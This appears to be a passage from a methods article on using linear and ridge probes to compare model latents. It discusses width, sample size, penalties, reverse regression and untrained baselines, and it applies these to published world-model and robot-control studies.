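Tuning the ridge penalty makes the scores look much more reasonable but does little to correct the ranking. Without a penalty, the better model, which has the wider latent, ranks below the other when there are fewer than about 2,500 samples. Tuning lowers that threshold only to about 2,250, because the wider probe already has about three samples per weight there and shrinking its weights improves its score little. With 1,000 samples, the wider latent would need a population R-squared of 0.94 to match the other model's score without a penalty, and 0.91 with the best one.

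### Latents with a few dominant directions

Ridge helps more when a latent's variance differs between directions, as it usually does in real latents. Suppose a latent of width 768 has 50 directions with variance 1 and 718 with variance 0.001, and the whole signal lies in the 50 high-variance directions. Its population R-squared is again 0.8. With 1,000 samples, least squares still scores 0.14, because it estimates all 768 weights regardless of the variances. A ridge probe with λ = 12.5 scores about 0.79.

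The penalty barely shrinks the weights in the 50 strong directions and nearly removes those in the 718 weak ones, leaving about 98 effective degrees of freedom. The best penalty for the equal-variance latent leaves 541, because it has no weak directions to suppress. If the signal lay in the 718 weak directions instead, the best ridge score would be about 0.55.

Two models of the same width and the same population R-squared can therefore score 0.79 and 0.55 with tuned penalties. The wide latent with dominant directions beats the equal-variance latent of width 192, so width alone does not determine which model a comparison favours.

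The participation ratio summarises this property. It is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 768 for the equal-variance latent and about 51 for the one with 50 dominant directions.

A low effective rank is not an advantage in itself. *RankMe* (2022) found that, among image models trained with the same method, those whose latents had a higher effective rank generally did better on linear classification. On a dataset of car models, though, the highest rank did not give the best score. The paper also advises against using rank to compare different methods, because rank is only one of the factors that determine performance.

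### When width raises the score

With plenty of samples, the held-out score approaches the population R-squared. Adding coordinates to a latent can never lower that value, even if the coordinates are not learned. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) builds on a classical result about random features. If a target is a sufficiently smooth function of the input, a linear readout of a wide enough set of random nonlinear features can almost certainly approximate it to any chosen accuracy. In the paper's bound, the required width grows in proportion to the number of targets and shrinks as the tolerated error grows.

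One simulation generated inputs by passing two factors through 256 fixed random cosine functions, then fed those inputs to a small neural network with random weights. Ridge probes with almost no penalty, fitted on 8,000 samples, recovered both factors with an R-squared near 1 once the network was about 100 units wide. At that width, the random network scored as well as one trained to output the factors.

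Image models do not reach that limit at their usual widths. Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with people and animals, and trained probes to predict 12 position coordinates from the latents of DINOv3-B/16, an image model of width 768. With tuned penalties and 5,000 training scenes, the probes reached an R-squared of 0.91 on the trained model and 0.66 on an untrained copy. Probes on the raw pixels, shrunk to 3,072 numbers per image, reached 0.995, so ranking by R-squared alone would put the pixels above every encoder they tested.

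### Predicting the latent from the target

To tell a latent organised around the factors from a rich collection of features that merely contains them, Kutluozen and colleagues run the regression backwards. They predict the latent h from the factors z and compute the share of the latent's total variance that the factors explain:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1-\frac{E\,\lVert h - Wz - \mu\rVert^2}{E\,\lVert h - E[h]\rVert^2}$$

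W and μ are the weights and intercept that minimise the error. Suppose 12 coordinates of a latent of width 768 hold 12 independent factors exactly, and the other 756 have the same variance but are unrelated to the factors. The ordinary probe can score 1, while the reverse score is 12/768, or about 0.016.

In the simulation at width 1,024, three kinds of network had an ordinary R-squared of 1.000, but the reverse score was 0.99 for a network trained with weight decay, 0.78 for one trained without it and about 0.2 for a random one. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay matters because reading a factor from a low-variance direction requires large output weights, which weight decay penalises.

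The reverse regression, which predicts the latent from the factors, largely avoids the problem of width. A wider latent adds outputs to predict, but each prediction still uses the same number of weights. Replacing a fixed penalty with a tuned one changed DINOv3-B/16's reverse scores by at most 0.0042, but raised the untrained copy's ordinary score from 0.33 to 0.66. A high reverse score also means that the factors occupy high-variance directions, so a ridge probe can learn them from few samples.

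An intermediate value has to be read against the highest value possible. Twelve factors can explain at most as much variance as the first 12 principal components. In one of the two drawing styles, DINOv3-B/16 scored 0.21 out of a possible 0.61, so the factors explained 35 per cent of the variance they could have explained. For the untrained copy, they explained 5 per cent of their maximum.

The reverse score is still a poor way to rank models. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, the untrained DINOv3-B/16 scored 0.61 and the trained one 0.09. The untrained latents varied almost entirely along one direction, which tracked the shapes' simple properties. The result also depends on how researchers encode the factors. In two of six combinations of transformer and dataset, changing the encoding reversed whether the trained or untrained model scored higher. Factors stored along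 a curved surface also score low, no matter how faithfully the model preserves them.

### Matching the dimension

The most direct control for width is to give every probe the same number of inputs. Barenholtz needed this control because he compared language models with static word vectors, which have only 300 coordinates. He fitted 300 principal components on the training rows, reduced the models' latents to those components, and repeated the probes for places and historical figures under random splits.

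| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec word vectors | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B, full width | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 300 components | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-7B, full width | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B, 300 components | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Llama-2's lead over GloVe on latitude falls only from 0.41 to 0.39, so the number of coordinates explains very little of it. Whether a vector separates a place from its namesakes explains more. Barenholtz's static vectors for Wikipedia entries, which keep namesakes separate, also have 300 coordinates. On the entries they cover, they score 0.79 on latitude, 0.79 on longitude and 0.80 on year of death, compared with 0.77, 0.81 and 0.74 for Pythia and 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama-2. The comparison favours the entity vectors in one respect,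 since a language model has to work out which entity a name refers to.

Much of Llama-2's lead over the word vectors comes from putting places in the right country. Using the average coordinates of each place's true country as the prediction gives 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude is 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. Barenholtz concludes that a high decoding score does not show whether a model has a map of the world or associations between words. He also notes that his comparison cannot separate the effects of training data, objective, architecture, context and width.

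Keeping the same number of principal components from each model equalises the number of weights, but it can discard part of the signal. In the two-width example, cutting the equal-variance latent from 768 to 192 components keeps a quarter of its signal, so its population R-squared falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The latent with 50 dominant directions loses no signal from the same cut. Kutluozen and colleagues' models also differ in how much they would lose. DINOv3-B/16 needs 17 components to hold 90 per cent of the variance that the positions predict, while its untrained copies need 55 to 59. A cut to 32 components would therefore widen the gap between them.

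The best number of components also varies between models and sample sizes. Njaradi and colleagues probed Pythia checkpoints for sentence sentiment. With 2,000 labelled sentences, later checkpoints gained more from keeping few components, but with many more labels, accuracy kept rising as components were added. Reporting scores at several cut-offs is therefore safer than reporting a score at one.

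Random projection replaces the latent with a smaller number of random mixtures of its coordinates, without ranking directions by variance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it to reduce hidden states to 64 features. It treats the result as a measure of what survives compression rather than as a chance baseline, which is correct because the projected features still come from the trained model.

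Researchers can also match input sizes by enlarging the smaller input. *TriLens* (2026) detects false statements by language models from three features per layer, while the competing method uses one. As a control, the paper repeats a single feature three times to give the probe equally many inputs. For a linear ridge probe, this control has no effect, because repeating every coordinate three times is the same as dividing λ by 3, and tuning undoes that. The paper's stricter check, which compresses the three features per layer to the smaller size, does change the number of directions available to the probe.

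Padding the narrow latent with independent noise would be a fairer way to bring it up to the wider latent's width. Adding 576 noise coordinates of equal variance to the latent of width 192 gives it exactly the same expected scores as the wider latent, 0.14 without a penalty and 0.56 with the best one. Real latents would need padding with a realistic spread of variances, since very weak noise has almost no effect on a probe with a tuned penalty.

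Some studies instead put two sets of features into one probe to see what one adds to the other. A single penalty can then suppress the smaller set, so *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) uses banded ridge, which gives small sets their own penalty. Barenholtz found that appending the static vectors to the activations raised R-squared by at most 0.01. He scaled the two sets to a similar spread before joining them, and with more than 26,000 training places, the bias from a single penalty was probably small.

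### Comparing with an untrained copy

The score of an untrained copy shows how much of the trained model's score could come from width and architecture alone. In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) used this baseline to question reports that larger language models predict human reading better. They fitted unregularised probes to latents from seven Pythia models, with widths from 512 to 5,120, before and after training. The probes predicted reading times in three datasets and brain responses in two, and their score was the correlation between predictions and measurements.

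On four of the five datasets, the untrained models' scores rose significantly with model size at all four depths tested. Lin and colleagues then subtracted each untrained model's score from the score of the same model after training. This difference shrank with model size in all 20 combinations of dataset and depth, and significantly in 14 of them. On three datasets it reached zero at a few billion parameters. Lin and colleagues conclude that untrained models should be a standard baseline.

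The trend may be partly due to the probes. Noise in an unregularised probe's weights lowers the correlation, and this noise increases with the width of the latent. Suppose the population R-squared is 0.02 for every trained model and 0.01 for every untrained one, and each probe has 52,959 training samples, as in the smallest of the three reading datasets. By the Gaussian formula, the difference in correlation between trained and untrained models is about 0.045 at width 512 and 0.027 at width 5,120, although training adds the same 0.01 to the population R-squared at both widths.

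This effect cannot fully explain the decline, because Lin and colleagues found the same decline with R-squared. For R-squared, the formula predicts that a constant contribution would grow slightly with width. They also repeated the analysis with ridge, but only with fixed penalties of 0.1 and 1. For uncorrelated, standardised coordinates, the best penalty at width 5,120 and a population R-squared of 0.1 is about 46,000 on a summed loss. It is therefore unclear whether the decline would persist with a tuned penalty.

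Subtraction causes trouble even with tuned penalties. Kutluozen and colleagues tested three sizes of DINOv3 on the 12 positions.

| Model | Width | Trained | Untrained | Difference | Reverse score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The smallest model gained most from training when the gain is measured as trained R-squared minus untrained R-squared, more than twice as much as the largest. But R-squared cannot exceed 1, so a high untrained score leaves little room for improvement. Training removes roughly three-quarters of the variance that the untrained copy leaves unexplained in the two smaller models and two-thirds in the largest, so most of the apparent decline with size disappears on this measure. The reverse score also falls with size,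 which suggests that these positions account for a smaller share of the variance in the larger models, even though they are easier to decode.

The untrained copy needs its own penalty. Its latents in this study had 14 to 29 times less total variance than the trained model's, so a fixed penalty of 1 shrank its probe's weights much more. For DINOv3-B/16, that penalty raised the apparent contribution of training, measured as the difference between the trained and untrained copies, from 0.25 to 0.55.

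Much of the input can also be decoded from a model with random weights, so an untrained model's score does not measure chance performance. Lin and colleagues cite *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* for the finding that a sentence's position and length account for most of what untrained GPT-2 XL predicts in one brain dataset. A baseline built directly from such features is easier to interpret. Barenholtz's static vectors and Kutluozen and colleagues' raw pixels are baselines of this kind for their respective targets.

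### Repeating the comparison at several sample sizes

The ranking of ELMo's layers changed with the number of samples, and refitting probes on growing subsets of the training data can reveal similar changes in other comparisons. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) describes such reversals as crossings between learning curves. In the two-width example, a study with 1,000 samples would rank the narrower model first with confidence, even though the wider model's learning curve would still be rising steeply.

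Reducing each curve to one number can again hide that the curves cross. *oLMpics* (2019) kept language models' representations fixed and trained a small readout network on 62 to 4,000 examples, several times with different random seeds. For each curve, it reports the highest accuracy and an average weighted towards small samples. The average favours models whose readouts learn from few examples, while the maximum is closer to what a readout could achieve with more data. The two numbers can therefore rank the same models differently.

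For latents with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, solving the ridge formula for the population value gives an estimate from one held-out score R² at the best penalty:

$$R^2_{\text{pop}} \approx \tfrac12\left(R^2+\sqrt{R^4+\frac{4p}{n}R^2\left(1-R^2\right)}\right)$$

The correction raises both scores in the first example, 0.76 at width 192 and 0.56 at width 768, to 0.8. It fails when a few directions dominate. For the latent with 50 strong directions, it raises a score of 0.79 to 0.93, although the true value is 0.8. A measured curve is better evidence than this formula. If the curves have not levelled off, the ranking at unlimited samples remains uncertain.

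The subsets should keep groups whole, as in cross-validation. Plotting the scores against the ratio of samples to width corrects for the wider model's extra weights only if the variances are similar in every direction.

### Trying a second kind of probe

Repeating the comparison with a second type of probe tests whether the ranking depends on ridge's bias toward strong directions or on using a linear readout. *Refit the Probe* replaced its linear probe with a network that had one hidden layer. For models trained with what the paper calls content supervision, the score rose from 0.961 to 0.969 for a transformer and from 0.804 to 0.852 for a Mamba model. The transformer stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 0.157 to 0.117.

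A ranking of models from ridge probes is better checked with a second family of probes that does not also favour high-variance directions. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) compared ridge with partial least squares, which predicts from a few combinations of coordinates that vary together with the target. The two methods gave moderately correlated results for image models and brain responses, and ridge generally preserved the order of the models. But both methods favour high-variance directions, so they can agree on a ranking for that reason alone. Least squares on a large sample would be a stronger check because it does not favour those directions.

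A nonlinear probe can detect nonlinear encodings of the target, but it has more weights to estimate. If it reverses the linear probe's ranking of two models, either one model encodes the target nonlinearly or the nonlinear probe overfits one model's latent more than the other's. Learning curves for both probes help distinguish these explanations.

### What a comparison should report

Readers need the following details to judge whether a difference between two models could come from the probe:

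1. The width and participation ratio of each latent, the number of training samples, and the number of independent groups they come from.
2. R-squared on the training and test samples for each target, with negative values left as they are. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* sets them to zero before averaging over brain locations. This keeps noisy locations from dominating the average, but also conceals how badly a probe failed there.
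3. The range of penalties, the chosen λ and its effective degrees of freedom for every model, with a separate search for each untrained copy.
4. Scores at several sample sizes, ideally up to the point where the curves level off.
5. Scores at several matched dimensions, with the method of reduction and the data used to fit it.
6. The untrained score next to the trained one, averaged over several initialisations, so that readers can calculate either a difference or a ratio.
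7. A baseline from the raw input or from simple features, such as static word vectors.
8. The reverse score and its ceiling, if the claim is that the model organises its latent around the target.
9. An interval for the difference between the models, from resampling the same test groups for both. Barenholtz resampled whole countries and centuries, because places in one country are not independent evidence.

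If there is time to add only two things to a table of tuned ridge scores, the most useful are learning curves and scores from untrained copies of the models, with the penalty tuned separately for those copies. Learning curves can show whether a ranking is due to having too few samples, and the untrained copies can show whether it is due to differences in width when samples are plentiful.

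## Two published comparisons, with and without a penalty

Two studies from 2026 obtained strongly negative probe scores. In response, one tuned a ridge penalty before comparing two world models, while the other kept least squares without a penalty and cut the scores off at −1 in its plots.

### Reading the same quantities from two world models

In *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, Donna Vakalis compares two world models on cheetah-run, a simulated running task. The first, from *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), is built to predict rewards and the long-run value of actions. The second, from *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), learns from video frames and actions without any reward. Both predict future latents instead of images.

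The two models' latents have no coordinates in common, so Vakalis fits probes that read the same quantities from both: the task's observations and its reward. Each model receives its current latent and the next five actions, and predicts the latent ẑ five steps later. Its encoder also converts the state that really followed into a latent z′. For a probe φ, the error at one such moment, called an anchor, is

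$$e_\phi = \frac{\left|\phi(\hat z) - \phi(z')\right|}{\sigma_\phi}$$

Here σ_φ is the standard deviation of φ(z′) across anchors. The operator error is the root mean square of these errors over all quantities and anchors.

This formula compares two readouts from the same probe and does not include the true value of the quantity. It would therefore still give an operator error for a probe that reads mostly noise, so the probe's R-squared has to be checked separately.

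In a pilot, Vakalis fitted probes without a penalty to the latents of a 19-million-parameter TD-MPC2 model trained on 80 tasks. The latents have width 768, and R-squared was strongly negative for some observables. For the comparison itself, she standardised the features, chose λ by grid search on a held-out part of the fitting data, and reported R-squared for every observable.

With these probes, three training runs of LeWorldModel had an average operator error of 0.384, against 0.840 for a TD-MPC2 model trained only on cheetah-run, a ratio of 0.457. Both models did better than a baseline that assumes nothing changes in five steps, which scored 1.33 and 1.40. That baseline is weak, because comparing two unrelated moments would give about 1.41. Predicting the average readout every time would score 1, so TD-MPC2 is a modest improvement on a constant prediction. Squaring the errors gives the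 share of the readouts' variance that the predictions miss, which is 71 per cent for TD-MPC2 and 15 per cent for LeWorldModel.

### Applying the error formula to the pilot

Vakalis does not give the pilot's sample size, so any explanation of the pilot's negative scores is an inference. The main comparison used 1,552 anchors from 16 episodes, half of them for fitting. With those 776 training samples and a width of 768, the Gaussian formula would give a noise multiplier of about 111.

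TD-MPC2's latents, however, have fewer independent directions than coordinates. Hansen and colleagues divide each latent into groups of eight coordinates and apply a softmax to each group, so its values are positive and sum to one. Any coordinate in a group therefore equals one minus the sum of the other seven. A latent of width 768 has 96 groups with seven independent directions each, or 672 in total. Predicted latents pass through the same softmax, so the dependence also holds for probes on predictions.

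The models in the main comparison are narrower than the one in the pilot. Hansen and colleagues use a width of 512 for single tasks, and Maes and colleagues use 192 by default. The table gives the expected R-squared with 776 training samples when the population R-squared is 0.8, calculated from the earlier formulas with p set to the number of independent directions.

| Latent | Width | Independent directions | No penalty | Best penalty |
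|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 192 | 192 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| TD-MPC2, single task | 512 | 448 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| TD-MPC2, pilot | 768 | 672 | −0.50 | 0.53 |

The pilot's negative scores fit this calculation over a wide range of sample sizes. With 672 directions and a population R-squared of 0.8, the expected score is below zero between about 500 and 840 samples. At a population R-squared of 0.5, it is below zero for any sample size up to about 1,340. At 0.95, the score with 776 samples would be 0.62, which is consistent with only some observables failing.

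Exact collinearity helps the probe here, but rounding can undo the benefit. If the network computes its latents in single precision, each group's sum will differ from one by roughly 10⁻⁷. A double-precision solver may treat those rounding errors as 96 extra coordinates, because the scale of a coordinate doesn't affect least-squares predictions. The expected score at 776 samples would then drop from −0.50 to about −21. Even a tiny ridge penalty prevents this drop.

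The formulas suit LeWorldModel unusually well because Maes and colleagues train its latents to resemble a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. They suit TD-MPC2 less well because its softmax favours sparse latents, in which many coordinates stay near zero most of the time, so some training samples have more leverage than others.

### The checks on the comparison

Even with a tuned penalty, TD-MPC2's probes are still at a disadvantage of about 0.11 in the table, so the difference in operator error could come partly from the probes. Vakalis tested this by keeping only the seven observables that both models' probes predict with an R-squared of at least 0.7. The ratio fell from 0.457 to 0.395, which widens LeWorldModel's lead. This is good evidence that poorly predicted observables did not cause the gap. The cutoff does not make the probes equally accurate, though, since one model's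 probe could score 0.98 on an observable and the other's 0.71.

A second check replaced the ridge probe with a neural network that had one hidden layer of 64 units and a tuned weight decay. The operator errors rose to 0.494 and 0.997, and the ratio rose to 0.495. The order of the models does not depend on a linear readout, but at 0.997, TD-MPC2's predictions are no better than a constant on this measure. The check also doesn't remove the difference in width, because the hidden layer has about 33,000 weights for a latent of width 512 and about 12,000 for one of width 192, with the same 776 samples for both.

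Training on many tasks does not explain TD-MPC2's result either, because a multitask version scored 0.833. Errors in a probe's weights raise the operator error if the model predicts badly in directions unrelated to the observable. Repeating the comparison with fewer anchors would test more directly whether width matters. If this effect were large, TD-MPC2's error would rise faster than LeWorldModel's as the number of anchors fell.

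Vakalis names the probe as a confounder and draws no general conclusion about which kind of model is better. The comparison covers one environment and two architectures, and includes no model trained to reconstruct its input, such as DreamerV3. The two models also differ in how they predict, since LeWorldModel predicts five steps ahead at once while TD-MPC2 takes five single steps. LeWorldModel sees pixels, while TD-MPC2's default encoder receives the task's observations directly, so some of the quantities the probe predicts are already inputs to TD-MPC2.

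The anchors also come from only 16 episodes, about 97 from each, and Vakalis does not say whether anchors from the same episode were split across the two halves. If so, the R-squared values are probably too high and the chosen penalties too small. The 95 per cent interval for TD-MPC2, 0.79 to 0.89, is too narrow if it treats anchors as independent, although a gap of 0.456 would still be clear with a much wider interval.

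The paper's other main result does not depend on the penalty, because it uses no fitted probes. For five sizes of TD-MPC2, Vakalis computed the operator error from the models' own reward and value predictions and from 16 principal components of their latents. The error had a rank correlation of −0.90 with the reward the models earned. She presents this only as a correlation because there were just five models.

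### A large error that a penalty may not cure

Maes and colleagues ran linear probes on LeWorldModel and on DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen image encoder. In Push-T, a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block, the probes predicted the agent's position.

| Model | Squared error, linear probe | Correlation, linear probe | Squared error, neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 1.888 | 0.977 | 0.003 |
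| LeWorldModel | 0.052 | 0.974 | 0.004 |

DINO-WM's linear probe has 36 times the squared error of LeWorldModel's, but a slightly higher correlation. LeWorldModel's error is almost exactly 1 minus its squared correlation, which suggests that the targets have variance 1. DINO-WM's R-squared would then be about −0.89, even though its squared correlation is 0.95.

The correlation of 0.977 suggests that the predictions had the wrong scale or offset, perhaps because the probe had not converged or because its test data differed from its training data. A ridge penalty would not necessarily correct the scale or offset. If the error of 1.888 had come from noise in the weights, caused by too few samples for the width, the correlation would have dropped to about 0.59.

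### Unpenalised probes on a robot-control model

Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, used probes to investigate why a robot-control model fails in altered surroundings. The model, π0, turns camera images and written instructions into movements. For each of four suites, they trained it on ten simulated tasks in sequence, replaying stored frames from earlier tasks. The model kept its skill at the earlier tasks in their original form, but when the lighting, camera angle, object layout or another feature changed, success on those tasks often fell to about zero after training on one or two further tasks.

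The model may have lost track of where things are, or it may still encode their positions in a form that its later stages cannot use. To find out, Ruiz and colleagues fitted least-squares probes for the position of the robot's hand and of the object it handles. The latents came from the model's image-and-language part and from its action part. They tested each probe in three ways:

- The in-domain probe learned from original scenes and predicted unseen episodes of the same kind.
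- The transferred probe learned from original scenes and predicted altered ones.
- The refitted probe learned from altered scenes and predicted unseen altered episodes.

All cross-validation kept whole episodes together. Of the three probes, the transferred one scored lowest in 96.6 per cent of cases for the hand and 92.9 per cent for the object. For the object, its median R-squared was −1.32 on the image-and-language latents and −3.33 on the action latents, so its squared error was 2.3 and 4.3 times that of predicting the mean. The refitted probes' scores recovered in most cases, but not to the level of the in-domain probes.

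Ruiz and colleagues plot every score below −1 at −1 and mark it with an open symbol. This keeps the axis readable and, unlike setting negative scores to zero, leaves the failure visible. But both medians are below −1, so more than half of the transferred object scores appear at the same height, and a reader cannot see that the action latents did much worse. The medians must come from the scores before flooring. An average taken after flooring would mislead. For example, scores of 0.5 and −9.5 average −4.5, but flooring the second score at −1 raises the average to −0.25.

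### Why the size of the scores is uncertain

Ruiz and colleagues do not report the widths or the number of frames behind each probe. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, give widths of 2,048 for the image-and-language part and 1,024 for the action part. For the original scenes, the evaluation settings set an upper limit on the number of frames, because there were 50 episodes per task, latents were saved every five actions, and five-fold cross-validation trains on four-fifths of the episodes.

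| Suite | Action limit per episode | Saved frames per episode, at most | Training frames, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 44 | 1,760 |
| Object | 280 | 56 | 2,240 |
| Goal | 300 | 60 | 2,400 |
| LIBERO-10 | 520 | 104 | 4,160 |

Successful episodes end early and neighbouring frames are similar, so the effective numbers are smaller. In three of the four suites, the ceiling is within about 20 per cent of the width of the image-and-language latents, the range in which an unregularised probe is least reliable.

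The in-domain probes nevertheless predicted the hand's position well, so ordinary overfitting can't be severe for that target, perhaps because a simulated position contains hardly any noise. But a probe can do well in-domain and still have errors in its weights that only matter after a shift.

Suppose a latent of width 1,024 has 24 directions with variance 1 that carry the target, and 1,000 directions with variance 0.0001 that do not. The population R-squared is 0.99, and the probe has 1,500 independent training frames. By the Gaussian formula, a least-squares probe scores 0.97 on new frames from the original scenes. If the weak directions vary ten times as widely in the altered scenes, and the relation between latent and target and everything else stay the same, the same probe scores −1.12. The whole drop comes from noise in the unpenalised weights. A ridge probe with λ = 4 scores 0.99 on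 both sets of scenes.

The object's position may also vary less in altered scenes, because a robot that fails at its task often leaves the object where it was. That would lower R-squared even if the probe's typical error stayed the same. Reporting the error in centimetres would let readers distinguish a worse probe from a less variable position.

### What the refitted probes support

The refitted and transferred probes are tested on the same altered scenes and targets, so a less variable target cannot explain the difference between their scores. When a refitted probe scores clearly above zero on unseen episodes, the latents still carry linearly readable information about position. Such a score supports the claim by Ruiz and colleagues that the information survives in a form the original readout cannot use. The percentages alone do not support it, because a refitted probe scoring −0.5 would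 also beat a transferred one scoring −3.33, even though both scores are below zero.

Part of a positive score may come from timing alone. Researchers could measure that part by swapping the target sequences between episodes. The hand is the easier target, which Ruiz and colleagues attribute to the model receiving the robot's joint readings as input. However, Black and colleagues block the image and language tokens from attending to those readings, so the readings can inform only the action latents.

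The refitted scores may also be too low. Most altered versions of a task have 30 to 50 scenes, and a few have 10 or fewer. If the probes were fitted to one kind of alteration at a time, using every saved frame, 30 scenes from the Spatial suite would give at most 1,056 training frames. That maximum is close to the action latents' width of 1,024, which would put the fit almost exactly at the interpolation peak.

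### What a penalised rerun would need to show

A rerun would tune λ on the original scenes, holding out whole episodes, and apply the resulting probe to the altered ones. It should also compare that probe with a constant prediction, the average position in the original scenes, because a strong penalty shrinks the transferred probe's predictions towards that constant. The constant can score below zero, for example −1 if the object's average position moves by one standard deviation.

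If the penalised probe scored well above zero on altered scenes, the large negative scores would mostly be due to unpenalised weights, and the case for misaligned latents would be much weaker. A score close to the constant prediction's would mean that the penalty had removed the harmful weights without producing a usable readout. If the score stayed far below the constant prediction's, the relation between latent and position would have changed in the strong directions too, as Ruiz and colleagues suspect.

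The refitted probes need the same penalty search, run on the altered scenes, because ridge would probably raise their scores most where there are few scenes. The squared correlation of the transferred probes would be a further test that requires no new fits. If it were high while R-squared was negative, the altered scenes would mainly be shifting or stretching the readout, which is a milder misalignment than a change of direction.

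Even a complete rerun would cover only one model, trained once with one replay method. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, so a probe's failure on altered scenes does not prove that the robot fails for the same reason.
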